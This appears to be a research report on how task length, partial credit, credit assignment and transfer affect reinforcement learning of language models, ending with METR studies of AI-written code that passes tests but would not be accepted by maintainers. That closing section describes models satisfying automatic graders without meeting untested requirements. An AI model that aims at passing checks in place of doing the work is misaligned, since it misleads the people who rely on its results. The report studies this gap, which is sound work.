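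Ord assumes that the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 use at least 10,000 tokens per attempt. He guesses that a model produces a million tokens per attempt on software tasks that take a person an hour or two. The information per token is therefore less than 1/10,000 of a bit, and less than a millionth of a bit on those software tasks. He concludes that reinforcement learning gives a model between a thousand and a million times less to learn from per hour of training than pre-training does.

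Length can reduce the information in two ways. The same single bit has to cover more tokens, and the bit itself shrinks if the model passes less often. The most a pass-or-fail score can convey is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is one bit at a pass rate of 50% and falls towards zero on either side. In the example with q = 0.7, an attempt at the ten-step task is worth up to 0.19 bits and an attempt at the twenty-step task less than 0.01. If every step takes equally many tokens, the longer task gives about 40 times less information per token.

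Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits and that a model may not absorb all the information it gets in either kind of training. He also notes that some information is more valuable than other information. Knowing whether a program works, for example, is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a message board. He guesses that reinforcement learning makes models much better at the things they train on but adds less breadth than pre-training did.

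The essay on beren.io bases its reply on this difference in value. Pre-training supplies many bits, but most are irrelevant to completing a particular task, whereas a pass or failure shows whether the model completed it. The essay points out that reinforcement learning often brings large gains within a few hundred updates, and sometimes within ten. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well, even though it gives feedback on every token. The essay offers no experiment to support its explanation. Still, any explanation has to account for the fact that reinforcement learning works, and Ord's ceiling doesn't predict how well.

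Mehta and colleagues' training run suggests how few bits may be enough. Kimi K2.7 Code made eight attempts at each of 1,700 tasks, about 13,600 in all. At one bit per attempt, the grades could have conveyed at most 1.7 kilobytes, about a page of plain text. Partial credit allowed somewhat more, but the total was still tiny compared with the model's trillion parameters. Even so, the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose by almost fifteen points.

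The beren.io essay agrees with Ord that the shortage of bits is real. Training can't overcome it if the model starts too far from success, so developers first train models on text and recorded attempts that resemble the tasks. The recorded attempts raise the pass rate enough for reinforcement learning to begin. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described imitation as the practical choice when good attempts are easy to produce but the model's own attempts don't differ enough. Imitation lets a developer train on a benchmark task with a single good solution and no mixed groups.

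It is uncertain how expensive this will make long tasks. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates that developers need 10,000 times as much computing power for reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model think 100 times longer. He based this on charts published by OpenAI. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the charts have few data points and no numbers on one axis, and that better training algorithms change the result considerably. In one comparison, an improved method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from the same increase in computing power.

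Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, a model needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems. By December, a newer model needed about 5 million. In two years, an AI's attempt at a job that takes a person a week may be much shorter and cheaper than it is now. This doesn't refute Ord's limit on information per attempt, since Epoch AI was answering his argument about computing power.

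### What theory shows about length

Researchers have also asked whether length makes reinforcement learning harder, apart from the resources each attempt uses. Jiang and Agarwal conjectured in 2018 that the number of attempts needed must grow in proportion to the number of steps, called the horizon. Wang, Du and colleagues disproved this for a large class of problems in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020).

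Their proof assumes a finite number of situations, called states, and a finite number of actions. Rewards are never negative and may all come at the end, and they total at most 1 per attempt, whatever its length. Under these conditions, an algorithm can find a near-optimal way of acting after a number of attempts that grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. Going from a thousand steps to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises their bound at most about eightfold. The number of attempts grows much faster with the number of states, roughly with its fifth power.

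The algorithm needs so few attempts because it reuses what it has seen. Once it has recorded the result of an action in a given state, it can use that record to simulate any other plan that passes through that state. The twenty-step chain is easy for such an algorithm because it can track how far it has got, work out how to return there and try something new. GRPO instead has the model make attempts in its usual way until one succeeds, so the exponential number of attempts in the example is partly due to GRPO and would not arise with every method.

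However, the theorem is not very reassuring for language models. The natural state for a language model is all the text so far. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible texts of just ten tokens, and a bound that grows with the fifth power of that number is useless. The same state also hardly ever comes up twice, so the model can't reuse what it learned there unless it generalises across different texts that describe similar situations. And Wang and colleagues count attempts without accounting for the extra computation that longer ones take.

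In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) study whether a learner needs more data when only the outcome is scored than when every step is scored. The learner gets a fixed set of finished attempts, each with a single total score. The paper assumes that the total is the sum of hidden rewards for the individual steps and that the true reward function is on a known list of candidates. The learner picks the candidate whose step rewards add up most closely to the observed totals, then treats those step rewards as if they were real scores.

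They prove that the error in estimating how well any given way of acting would do is, with high probability, at most about

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / N)

where H is the horizon, N is the number of attempts in the collection, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage. It compares how often the way of acting takes a certain action in a certain state with how often the collection contains that combination, and takes the largest ratio. If C stays the same, doubling the length of the task requires eight times as many attempts for the same accuracy. That is a lot, but in the example with q = 0.7, going from ten steps to twenty made successes 35 times rarer, and the next ten steps would do so again.

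Whether C grows with task length depends on how the steps are connected. On an exam with 20 separate questions where the examiner reports only the total mark, a student who gets 70% of the questions right will almost never hand in a perfect paper. But across many such papers, every question has plenty of right answers, and comparing the totals reveals which answers earned marks. Here C is 1/0.7, or about 1.4, however many questions there are. In the step chain, the model reaches the last step only if it got all the earlier ones right. With 20 steps and a 70% chance of getting each one right, C is 1/0.7²⁰, or about 1,250, and it grows exponentially with the number of steps.

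An exam marked all-or-nothing would behave like the chain. The last answer earns the mark only if all the others are right, so the state has to include whether they were. The favourable result therefore applies most naturally to whole tasks with partial credit, where each part of the work adds to the score separately. If a language model's state is the entire preceding text, C can become as large as in the chain even when exam answers are marked separately, because each exam script has a unique history. How far the result still holds depends on how well the model generalises across similar texts, which the theorem doesn't address.

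Jia and colleagues also assume that the data already exist. When a model has to find good behaviour through its own attempts, as in GRPO, scoring outcomes can be exponentially worse than scoring steps. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves this for some problems, but also gives an efficient algorithm for problems with good coverage. The three results are compatible because extra steps do limited harm if the learner often reaches the later parts of the task, and exponential harm if it hardly ever does.

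### Partial credit and checkpoints

Developers therefore try to give the model something to learn from before it can finish the task. The simplest method is to score how far it gets. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. It gives models the whole attack but scores them by how many steps they complete. A model that got each step right 70% of the time would finish all 32 about once in 90,000 attempts. But it would complete between two and three steps on average, and some attempts would get further than others.

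GRPO can learn from those differences. With twenty steps, q = 0.7 and groups of eight, a pass-or-fail score gives it something to learn from in fewer than one group in a hundred. Scoring the same attempts by the number of steps completed before the first mistake gives it something to learn from in more than 9,999 groups out of 10,000.

Much of the work that pass-or-fail scoring discards is partly successful. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) sorts a model's attempts during GRPO training into full successes, complete failures and partial successes, which reached at least one milestone but failed the task. Partial successes made up 39% to 47% of the attempts, and all of them scored zero. Full successes stayed below 27%. The paper counts every other attempt as yielding no learning signal, which overstates the loss, because GRPO also learns from failures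 in groups that also contain a success. But pass-or-fail scoring penalises a partial success in such a group as much as a complete failure.

The same paper finds that GRPO reached 76.7% on short tasks and 53.5% on long ones. This gap doesn't by itself show that length impairs learning, since a model would do worse on longer tasks even if it had learned equally well from them.

Partial credit has limits. If no attempt gets past the fifth stage, the model will learn to reach that stage reliably, and then every attempt will get the same score again. Someone also has to define the stages and write a check for each one. The stages have to be necessary for finishing the job; otherwise, a model that finds another route might complete the whole task without getting credit for them.

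### Partial credit on synthetic websites

*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested partial credit on website tasks. The researchers had a language model generate 500 small websites, such as shops, banks and clinics, each with 15 to 30 pages and a database. Each site came with tasks that a program could check by looking at the database. Many sites had broken links, contradictory records or missing buttons, and only 48.6% of the tasks were possible. The researchers used ordinary programs and language-model checkers to find and repair the defects, which took about 18 minutes per site and raised the share of possible tasks to 94.8%.

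For every task they wrote a list of necessary conditions, such as reaching the right page or creating the right record. The model's progress in a state s is the weighted share of conditions that the state meets:

Ψ(s) = Σ wᵢφᵢ(s) / Σ wᵢ

Here φᵢ is 1 if condition i holds and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is its weight. After each action the model gets a reward of

success + α × (Ψ after − Ψ before) − γ × rejected − η

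Success is 1 if the action completes the task and 0 otherwise. "Rejected" is 1 if the model tried to make an invalid change to the database, and η is a small penalty for every action, which discourages unnecessary actions. α and γ are constants that weight progress and rejected changes.

Rewarding the change in progress stops a model from collecting the same reward twice by adding an item to its basket, removing it and adding it again, because removing the item loses what adding it gained. The sum of the middle term over an attempt depends only on the progress between start and finish, as if the grader had given partial credit at the end. Giving that credit after each action also provides the algorithm with information about which actions helped.

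The researchers trained a very small model, with fewer than 10 million parameters, on 350 of the sites and tested it on 75 others. It completed 58.7% of the tasks when trained with the full reward and 42.6% when trained without credit for progress. Leaving out the check that tasks were possible lowered the success rate even more, to 38.5%, although the model still got partial credit. An impossible task produces only failures, however good the grader or the model is. So before concluding that a task's pass rate is zero because of its length, a developer should make sure that the task can be done.

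Unless later results contradict it, this is good evidence that graded stages help a weak model learn, because Zhang and colleagues changed only the reward and kept the sites, tasks and model the same. But the tasks were short and artificial compared with a week of professional work, and the model was thousands of times smaller than the models that companies sell.

### Starting partway through

A developer can also shorten a task without changing its goal by starting the model from a half-finished state, such as a copy of a software project with the first half of the work done. At q = 0.7, a model that starts after step ten of twenty has a 2.8% chance of finishing, and 84% of groups of 64 are mixed.

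If training on the second half raises q there from 0.7 to 0.9, the model's chance of completing the whole task from the beginning rises to 0.7¹⁰ × 0.9¹⁰, or about 1%. The share of mixed groups among those that start from the beginning rises from 5% to 47%. The developer can then move the starting point earlier, so the model ends up doing all twenty steps without ever having to get through twenty unfamiliar ones by luck.

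This requires an environment that the developer can save and restore, and a way to reach the intermediate states, which can come from a person's solution or one of the model's own better attempts. Both are often available for a benchmark of software tasks, because the sandboxes are easy to copy and the tasks usually come with a reference solution. Neither is available for a negotiation with a real customer.

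Related methods start several attempts from the same intermediate point and compare how they end, using extra computing power to find out which choice at that point was better. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* instead divides the work at "reasoning points", each of which contains everything the model needs in order to continue. Training the model to get from one point to the next lies somewhere between imitation and reinforcement learning. The paper shows theoretically that this gives an exponentially clearer signal than a score at the end and can still lead to the behaviour that the final score rewards.

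### Which step deserved the credit

Even in a mixed group, the score doesn't show which part of an attempt was good. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so if a model gets nineteen steps right and fails the last one, training makes all twenty less likely. With enough attempts, the errors average out. In the ten-step example, any given step is correct in every passing attempt and in 69% of the failing ones, so on balance the algorithm reinforces the correct step. But the averaging takes many passing attempts, and those are rare.

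Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of work on it, explains that in a longer attempt, more actions share one score and a longer chain of consequences separates an early decision from the result. The survey adds that each extra step doesn't add a fixed amount of noise to the updates, because the noise depends on how the actions relate to each other and on which attempts the model tends to make. It mentions one study in which agents fell into safe, repetitive behaviour when they got a score only at the end, but treats this as one observed failure rather than a general rule.

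One remedy is to train a second model, called a critic, that estimates at every point how likely the attempt is to succeed. Each action gets credit if it raises the estimate and blame if it lowers it. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) tests a version that relies less on the critic where its predictions are unreliable. Across five benchmarks and three starting models, this version beat the other training methods in most settings, by up to 4.1 percentage points. The critic learns from final outcomes, so nobody has to score the individual steps.

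Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VICT*, got larger gains by taking the grader apart. Many automatic graders run a series of checks and then report a single number. In a simulated shop, the checks might be whether the model bought the right kind of product, in the right colour and within the budget. Their method, which stands for Verifier-Instrumented Credit Tracing, works in four stages:

1. A programmer rewrites the grader so that it reports each check separately, and tests that the checks still add up to the original score.
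2. During training, software records which action supplied the evidence for a check or changed its result, such as choosing the colour.
3. The method looks for the checks that decided the outcome. In a better-than-average attempt, these are checks without which the score would have been lower, and in a worse-than-average one, checks that would have raised the score if the model had met them.
4. The actions linked to those checks get a limited addition to or deduction from their advantage. All other actions keep the ordinary one.

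The method makes no correction if the link between an action and a check is unclear. The model never sees the checks, and the final score still determines the main part of the advantage.

The researchers tested VICT on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and on WebShop, where the model must find and buy a suitable product. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on groups of eight attempts and averaged VICT's results over three runs. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

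| Model and benchmark | GRPO | VICT |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 72.8 | 91.0 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, WebShop | 56.8 | 81.7 |
| 7 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 77.6 | 93.7 |
| 7 billion parameters, WebShop | 66.1 | 83.6 |

Most of the improvement doesn't require careful tracing. When Li and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter model a reward for each check it met, it reached 88.6% on ALFWorld and 78.2% on WebShop, about two-thirds of the full gain. Accurate tracing added the rest. When the links between actions and checks were assigned at random, the results were barely better than GRPO's. Some competing methods that don't look inside the grader also came close, and the best reached 91.4% on ALFWorld.

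Adapting a grader took between 6.5 and 11.5 hours of work and at most 238 lines of code, and training took 12% to 17% longer. That is little extra work or time for a developer, but the attempts were short, with a limit of 50 steps in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop. The researchers acknowledge that a grader with many interdependent checks would be harder to take apart, and that VICT doesn't suit graders that judge the work as a whole. VICT also can't help a model that fails mainly because it never finds the right actions.

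A long task is hard to learn from when the only feedback is a single pass or fail at the end. But a thorough automatic grader for a long task usually contains many smaller checks, because programmers test complicated work that way. A benchmark's author may publish only the total score, but anyone with the grader's code can get the results of the individual checks.

### The continuous scale

The continuous scale that Open Philanthropy asked for helps both the public and developers because it shows differences between models that a pass-or-fail score can hide. Suppose one model gets 70% of steps right and another gets 75%. With pass-or-fail scoring on twenty-step tasks, they would complete 0.08% and 0.3% of tasks, so both would probably score zero on a fifty-task benchmark. If the score were instead the number of steps completed before the first mistake, they would average 2.3 and 3.0, and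 the public could see which model was ahead.

The same count distinguishes better from worse attempts by a single model, which GRPO needs. A benchmark designer could instead keep the tasks pass-or-fail and add easier ones, but training on the easier tasks would also prepare a model for the harder ones. If a funder insisted on long tasks with a single pass-or-fail score, the tasks would be harder to train on for a while, but models would score zero until they were already close to doing the job.

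## Whether training on component skills improves whole tasks

Two benchmarks can be equally easy to train on and still differ greatly in how much useful ability a model gains from them. Publishing a benchmark might speed up AI if training on it also makes a model better at paid work, but will hardly do so if the model improves only on the benchmark itself. The effect of task size on capabilities externalities therefore depends partly on transfer, which is improvement on tasks the model didn't train on.

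Training on a component skill can raise a model's score on the benchmark used for training, on similar tests of the same skill, and on whole tasks that use the skill, but a gain on one doesn't guarantee a gain on the others. For example, Kovrigin and colleagues' training on EnvBench also improved scores on Repo2Run, which tests the same skill, but brought no clear gain on the broader tasks in Terminal-Bench.

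### Four hundred small exercises

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) trained models on component skills. They wrote 400 small environments, each of which generates unlimited problems of one type and checks the answers with a program. The problems include sorting a list, filling in a sudoku and finding an integral. The model has to work out each answer without running code, even though a computer can sort a list far more reliably, because the researchers wanted it to practise the reasoning involved, such as breaking a problem down and checking its own work.

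Each environment adapts its difficulty to the model. In the sorting environment, for example, a higher level means a longer list. The model starts at the lowest level, and the environment adds a harder one whenever the model gets at least 90% of the answers right at the current top level. Once the range of levels reaches a set width, the environment drops the easiest level each time it adds a new one. The model therefore keeps getting problems that it solves only some of the time. When Zeng and colleagues fixed the range at easy levels instead, the model soon mastered everything and stopped learning. When the fixed range included very hard levels, the model spent most of its attempts on problems of the wrong difficulty.

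The main comparison used a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had almost stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. Another 1,100 GPU-hours on the 400 environments raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points, while another 3,600 on the original 136,000 problems raised it by only 0.49 points. This comparison favours the new environments, since the model had little left to learn from the old problems. But the environments also did better than a collection of 103,000 maths problems, by about two points, when the researchers started from a model with no previous reinforcement learning.

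The variety of the exercises mattered more than their number. Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the environments and tested them on 50 others. Every model did better when trained on more environments, even though a single environment can generate endless problems. Training only on a benchmark of one narrow skill may therefore do little for other tasks, but the benchmark may still be useful as part of a large collection.

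These results are good evidence of transfer to similar tests but little evidence about whole tasks, because none of the six benchmarks requires the model to complete a job. Four consist of maths problems, and the other two test programming and logic puzzles. One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other capabilities. That is one seller's opinion, and Zeng and colleagues' results neither support nor contradict it.

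### Separate software skills, then an agent

Software engineering allows a more realistic test, because developers can train a model either on a whole bug fix or on its separate steps. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang et al., 2025) did both, starting with the steps. It trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to find the file that needs changing, edit the code, and write a test that exposes the bug. The model answers each of these requests in a single response, without exploring the project or running anything.

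In this first part of the training, the model learned from about 150 billion tokens of text, much of it from real software issues and code changes, and then imitated the recorded reasoning of a DeepSeek model. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning on the editing step alone, with a reward of 1 if the edit passed the tests and 0 if it didn't.

The team then turned the model into an agent that explores a project, edits files and reruns tests for up to 100 rounds, by training it to imitate 5,016 recorded attempts by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent solved 48.6% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt at each.

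Yang and colleagues tested how much the earlier training had helped by giving the same agent training to the original Qwen model and to the versions saved after each of the three stages. The version that had completed all three stages needed only about 100 recorded attempts to match the original model's best result, which had taken all 5,016. Training on separate steps can therefore greatly reduce the number of recorded attempts a model needs to learn a whole task.

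It is less clear how much of this came from the component skills. Roughly half of the 150 billion tokens came from synthetic data that included examples of agents at work, so the model had already been trained on something like the whole task. Reinforcement learning on code editing, the only stage with an automatic grader, made little difference to most results. The version without it usually did about as well after the same agent training, and that version did better before any agent training. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had tied the model too closely to the question-and-answer format. But it did help in long attempts, where the fully trained version was still solving more issues after 70 rounds, while the others had levelled off.

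A developer interested only in whole tasks might therefore still want benchmarks of component skills, because short attempts take less compute and are easier to learn from. But training on the separate steps was not enough on its own, since the model still needed examples of an agent at work.

### Combining skills

A model that is good at each step may still be bad at combining them. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) measured this by chaining together questions from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The first question in a chain might ask how much a babysitter earned, and the second might use ten times that amount as the price of a wallet. The grader checks only the final answer.

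The 3-billion-parameter starting model got 82.8% of single questions right. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 0.828², or about 68.6%, of the two-question chains, but it solved only 35.1%. This suggests that keeping track of a result and using it later is a separate skill, which the step-chain example in the previous section leaves out.

Practice on single questions did little to teach the model to solve chains of them. After reinforcement learning on ordinary GSM8K questions, it solved 39.4% of the two-question chains, compared with 56.2% after training on single questions and then on pairs. Lengthening the chains in stages raised the success rate on five-question chains to 9.8%. Training only on five-question chains didn't work, although the untrained model already solved 3.6% of them, slightly above the minimum pass rate that Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted. A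 random mixture of lengths with the same amount of computing power didn't work either. Motwani and colleagues also report that accuracy on unchained competition problems rose, in the best case to about twice its earlier level.

Larger models show a similar effect. *Composition-RL* (2026) compares ordinary reinforcement learning with a version that includes pairs of joined problems. On chains of three joined problems, including the pairs raised accuracy from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter one. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two separate maths skills often scored above 69% on each, but the gains didn't reliably carry over to problems that required both.

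Researchers disagree about how much help a model needs before it can learn to combine skills. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used functions that transform strings of text. The model knew what each function did separately and had to work out the result of applying one to the output of another. They concluded that reinforcement learning on such combinations can teach a model new skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a less favourable result with chains of algebra problems. A model that could already do each part learned nothing from reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts unless it had first imitated solutions to two-part chains.

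Differences in pass rate may explain some of the disagreement. A model that has imitated examples combining two parts might succeed at three-part tasks often enough to learn from them, while a model that has never combined two parts might fail every attempt.

Even when a model learns to combine skills, it may do so unevenly. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and use forms of calculation that hadn't come up in training. They learned to combine two sub-calculations of similar size before they learned long sequences in which each step builds on earlier ones, and some of those sequences remained difficult.

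These experiments suggest that component-skill benchmarks can help teach longer work, because a developer can build longer tasks out of them. The questions in GSM8K take a few lines each, and Motwani and colleagues turned them into longer tasks with a simple program and the existing answer key, without writing new questions or a new grader. However, the method requires that the answer to one question can be inserted into the next. This works for numbers, but if a program combined a phishing email with a copied login page, an answer key couldn't grade the result.

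### Parts compared with wholes

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same model on either single data-structure operations or whole sequences of them. Data structures are ways of organising data in a program, such as lists and search trees. A single operation might insert the number 4 at a given place in a list. In the longer tasks, the model carries out a series of insertions and deletions and reports the final list.

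Each problem has exactly one right answer, so a program can grade both kinds of task perfectly. The researchers trained both copies with GRPO for the same number of updates, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The main model was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen. They trained it on problems of length 5 to 10, tested it on problems up to length 30, and averaged the results over three runs.

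The copy trained on single operations usually improved at those but gained little or nothing on sequences. The copy trained on sequences became much better at them, and did about as well on single operations as the copy trained only on those. The difference between the two copies was greater when a sequence mixed insertions and deletions, and He and colleagues found the same pattern on these mixed sequences with two other models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The difference was greatest on tasks that require following several branches and then merging their results. Every copy could do the individual steps almost perfectly, but the one trained on single steps soon fell to nearly zero on the complete tasks as they grew longer.

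The researchers also give a mathematical explanation. Suppose a model makes a mistake on a single operation with probability ε, averaged over the situations in its training set. The probability that it fails a sequence of T operations is then at most

C_T × ε

where C_T is a coverage ratio like the one in Jia and colleagues' bound. Here it compares, for the worst-covered situation, how often that situation is expected to occur over the whole sequence with how often it occurred among the single operations. If the coverage is as good as possible, C_T equals T. A model with an error rate of 1% could then fail up to 20% of twenty-step sequences. If a sequence often leads to situations that were rare in training, the bound is much higher. If it leads to situations that never came up at all, a low error rate on single operations guarantees nothing.

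A low failure rate on whole sequences also limits the error rate on single operations, and this limit doesn't grow with the length of the sequence. If a wrong first step always ruins the sequence, a model that fails 5% of sequences can get the first step wrong at most 5% of the time. It must therefore be good at single operations too, as long as they resemble the first steps of the sequences. In real work, though, a model can often recover from a wrong first step, and then the limit doesn't apply.

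But training on sequences helped only modestly on tasks that required new skills, such as working in several dimensions. He and colleagues also tried a more practical test, in which a model has to choose the right software functions for a user's request and fill in the details. Training on requests that need one function call transferred poorly to requests that need several, while training on requests that need several worked for both. They call this evidence preliminary.

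If the same pattern holds for real jobs, whole tasks with automatic graders are more useful to developers than component skills, provided the model sometimes succeeds at them. That would undermine funders' hope that whole tasks are safe to publish. It would also count against the strong form of the claim, because the size of a benchmark's tasks would affect how much it speeds up AI, even if developers could train on all of them.

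### Office work and the limits of transfer

Mehta and colleagues found that training on whole software tasks improved results on other whole software tasks. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried something similar for office work in *LegoEnv*, with less consistent results. They built 5,465 environments from 223 business applications. A typical task is to pay the month's approved invoices, which may require finding the payment policy in one application and making the payments in another. A program then checks that the model changed the right records and no others. They evaluated on AutomationBench, a set of 600 business workflows that share no applications with the training tasks.

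The largest gains came from training two weaker models on a Qwen model's successful attempts at the tasks. All three models had 27 billion parameters. One of the weaker models went from 16.0% to 32.0% on AutomationBench, and the other went from 3.2% to 23.2%. Both also improved on MCP-Mark, which tests how well models use tools such as file systems and databases.

However, imitation also made both models worse at recognising when none of the available functions fits a request. Their scores on this part of a function-calling benchmark fell by five to eight points. The researchers point out that every training task required at least one change to the records, so declining was never the right response. One model's score also fell from 63.3% to 54.1% on tasks with several rounds of conversation.

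For reinforcement learning, Jiang and colleagues used the stronger model, whose attempts the others had imitated. It trained on 1,516 of the environments, and the same checking programs supplied the rewards. Its pass rate on AutomationBench rose from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3% within 40 updates, then stayed in that range for the rest of the 252 updates. Its reward on the training tasks rose throughout. After the first 40 updates, the model was mostly getting better at the training tasks, which could not be seen from the reward alone.

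Even the early gain may be due to chance. Only one of 18 comparisons between the trained and untrained versions was statistically significant at the 5% level, about what chance would produce. But 16 of the 18 favoured the trained version, so a small improvement is plausible. Reinforcement learning barely changed the model's ability to decline unsuitable calls, which went from 79.7% to 79.4%. Imitation training did weaken that ability, but the two methods started from different models, so the results don't show which one transfers better.

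The same researchers compared their environments with four other collections, all graded by programs. For each of the five, they trained the same model to imitate 2,229 successful attempts. The model scored 16.0% on AutomationBench before training, 29.5% after training on LegoEnv, and between 15.8% and 21.5% after training on the others. The collection with the lowest score didn't help on this benchmark, although it did on MCP-Mark. The collections differ in many ways, including the length of the attempts and the number of distinct tasks, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. But automatic grading and multi-step tasks clearly weren't enough to make the collections equally useful for training.

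### Why correlated scores don't show transfer

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others, but this correlation does not by itself show that training on any benchmark improves a model in general. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into one index of capability, and a model's position on the index predicts its individual scores well. Principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models, gives a similar picture. This combination accounts for about half of the variation between models, and all of its large weights are positive.

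One possible explanation is that models have one underlying ability, so any training that improves it helps everywhere. The other is that they have many unrelated abilities, and developers train all of them because customers want models that can do many things. The scores would look much the same in both cases.

Suppose that training on spreadsheets doesn't improve translation, or the reverse. Three developers train their models on both tasks, with small, medium and large budgets, and the models score 20%, 40% and 60% on both a spreadsheet benchmark and a translation benchmark. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, yet training a model only on spreadsheets wouldn't improve its translation. To measure transfer, researchers have to change one part of the training and keep the rest the same.

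Epoch AI found some evidence for the second explanation in a smaller pattern that remained after it removed the general trend. Several Claude models were relatively good at acting as agents but relatively weak at vision and advanced maths. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and the improvement apparently didn't spread to maths by itself. The pattern was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI doesn't treat it as strong evidence. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training environments also suggests this explanation, since they would have less need for them if a few environments improved everything. But developers might also buy them because training on each one improves many other tasks.

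Epoch AI proposes testing models on an unusual task that no developer has trained for, and checking whether the scores still follow the general trend. This is hard to do because outsiders don't know what developers have trained on. The test also wouldn't show whether training on component skills or on whole tasks had produced any transfer.

### The experiment that would settle it

A clean test of task size would vary only how much of the work each training task covers, keeping the subject, grader quality, starting model and amount of computing power the same. He and colleagues come close, using the same kinds of data structure, exact grading and the same number of updates for both copies of their model. But they don't report giving both copies the same amount of computing power. A sequence of ten operations usually takes longer to work through than a single operation, and it gives the model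 more practice per attempt.

Extra practice is unlikely to explain the whole difference. On the branching tasks, the copy trained on single steps already performed those steps almost perfectly, so more practice on them could have helped it little. The larger problem is that editing a list of numbers on paper is far from professional work, and He and colleagues want their finding tested on more realistic benchmarks.

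Software projects would be well suited to an experiment comparing training on stages with training on whole tasks. Researchers could take a few thousand large programming tasks with reference solutions and divide each into stages, saving a copy of the project at the start of every stage. One copy of a model would train on the separate stages, each graded by the tests that apply to it. Another would train on the complete tasks for the same number of processor hours, with partial credit from the same tests. The researchers would then test both models on new stages, new complete tasks, and complete tasks from another field.

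The researchers would need to choose a model of suitable ability. If it almost never got past the first stage of a complete task, the copy trained on complete tasks would learn little about the later stages, and the experiment would measure difficulty instead of transfer. If it nearly always succeeded at the separate stages, the copy trained on those would have little to learn. A third copy could train on the stages first and then on complete tasks, which is closer to what worked for Motwani and colleagues. Each version would need several training runs, because a gain of two or three points, like the one from reinforcement learning in LegoEnv, could easily be due to chance.

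If the copy trained on separate stages did as well on complete tasks as the other two, a funder would have little reason to consider task size when judging how much a benchmark might speed up AI development. If it did much worse, as He and colleagues' results suggest, an automatically graded benchmark of whole tasks would help developers more than a benchmark that tests the same skills separately.

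## What automatic graders miss in whole tasks

Whole tasks are worth more to developers only if a program can distinguish good work from bad, which may get harder as tasks grow. An arithmetic question has one requirement, the right number. A client's website has to work, but it should also be secure, readable, consistent with the company's other pages and easy for the next programmer to change. The client won't have written most of this down, and many websites would satisfy her. A program can only check what somebody has turned into a test, so its score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality that people care about. If proxies get worse as tasks get larger, task size does affect whether a benchmark is usable for training, but only through its effect on grading.

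Suppose the tests cover half of a task's requirements, and a model meets each untested requirement 95% of the time, independently. On a task with four requirements, the tests miss two, so work that passes is fully acceptable about 90% of the time. On a task with forty requirements, the tests miss twenty, and work that passes is fully acceptable only about 36% of the time. A pass is therefore much weaker evidence that the work is acceptable on the larger task, even though the tests are equally thorough. The actual decline would be less steep because real mistakes tend to cluster, as a careless attempt usually contains several.

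### Software that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares test scores with manual review of the same work. METR gave 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' maintainers, who look after the code and decide which changes to accept, had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. In 38% of attempts, the agent's code passed all the hidden tests that the original programmers had written for their own solutions. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's solutions by hand and found none that a maintainer could have accepted without further work.

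Only four of the 15 solutions passed the tests, so the finding about passing work is based on very few cases. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one didn't do what the task required. Except for the last, these problems were about as common in the eleven solutions that failed. METR could therefore infer little from a pass except that the code probably worked. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring a passing solution up to standard, about a third of the time the whole job had taken.

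METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger and more careful study. Four maintainers, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that five AI models had written for 95 issues. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of them. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each patch without being told whether a person or a model had written it. They also reviewed 47 patches by people, all of which the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. After METR adjusted for this strictness, the results still implied that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

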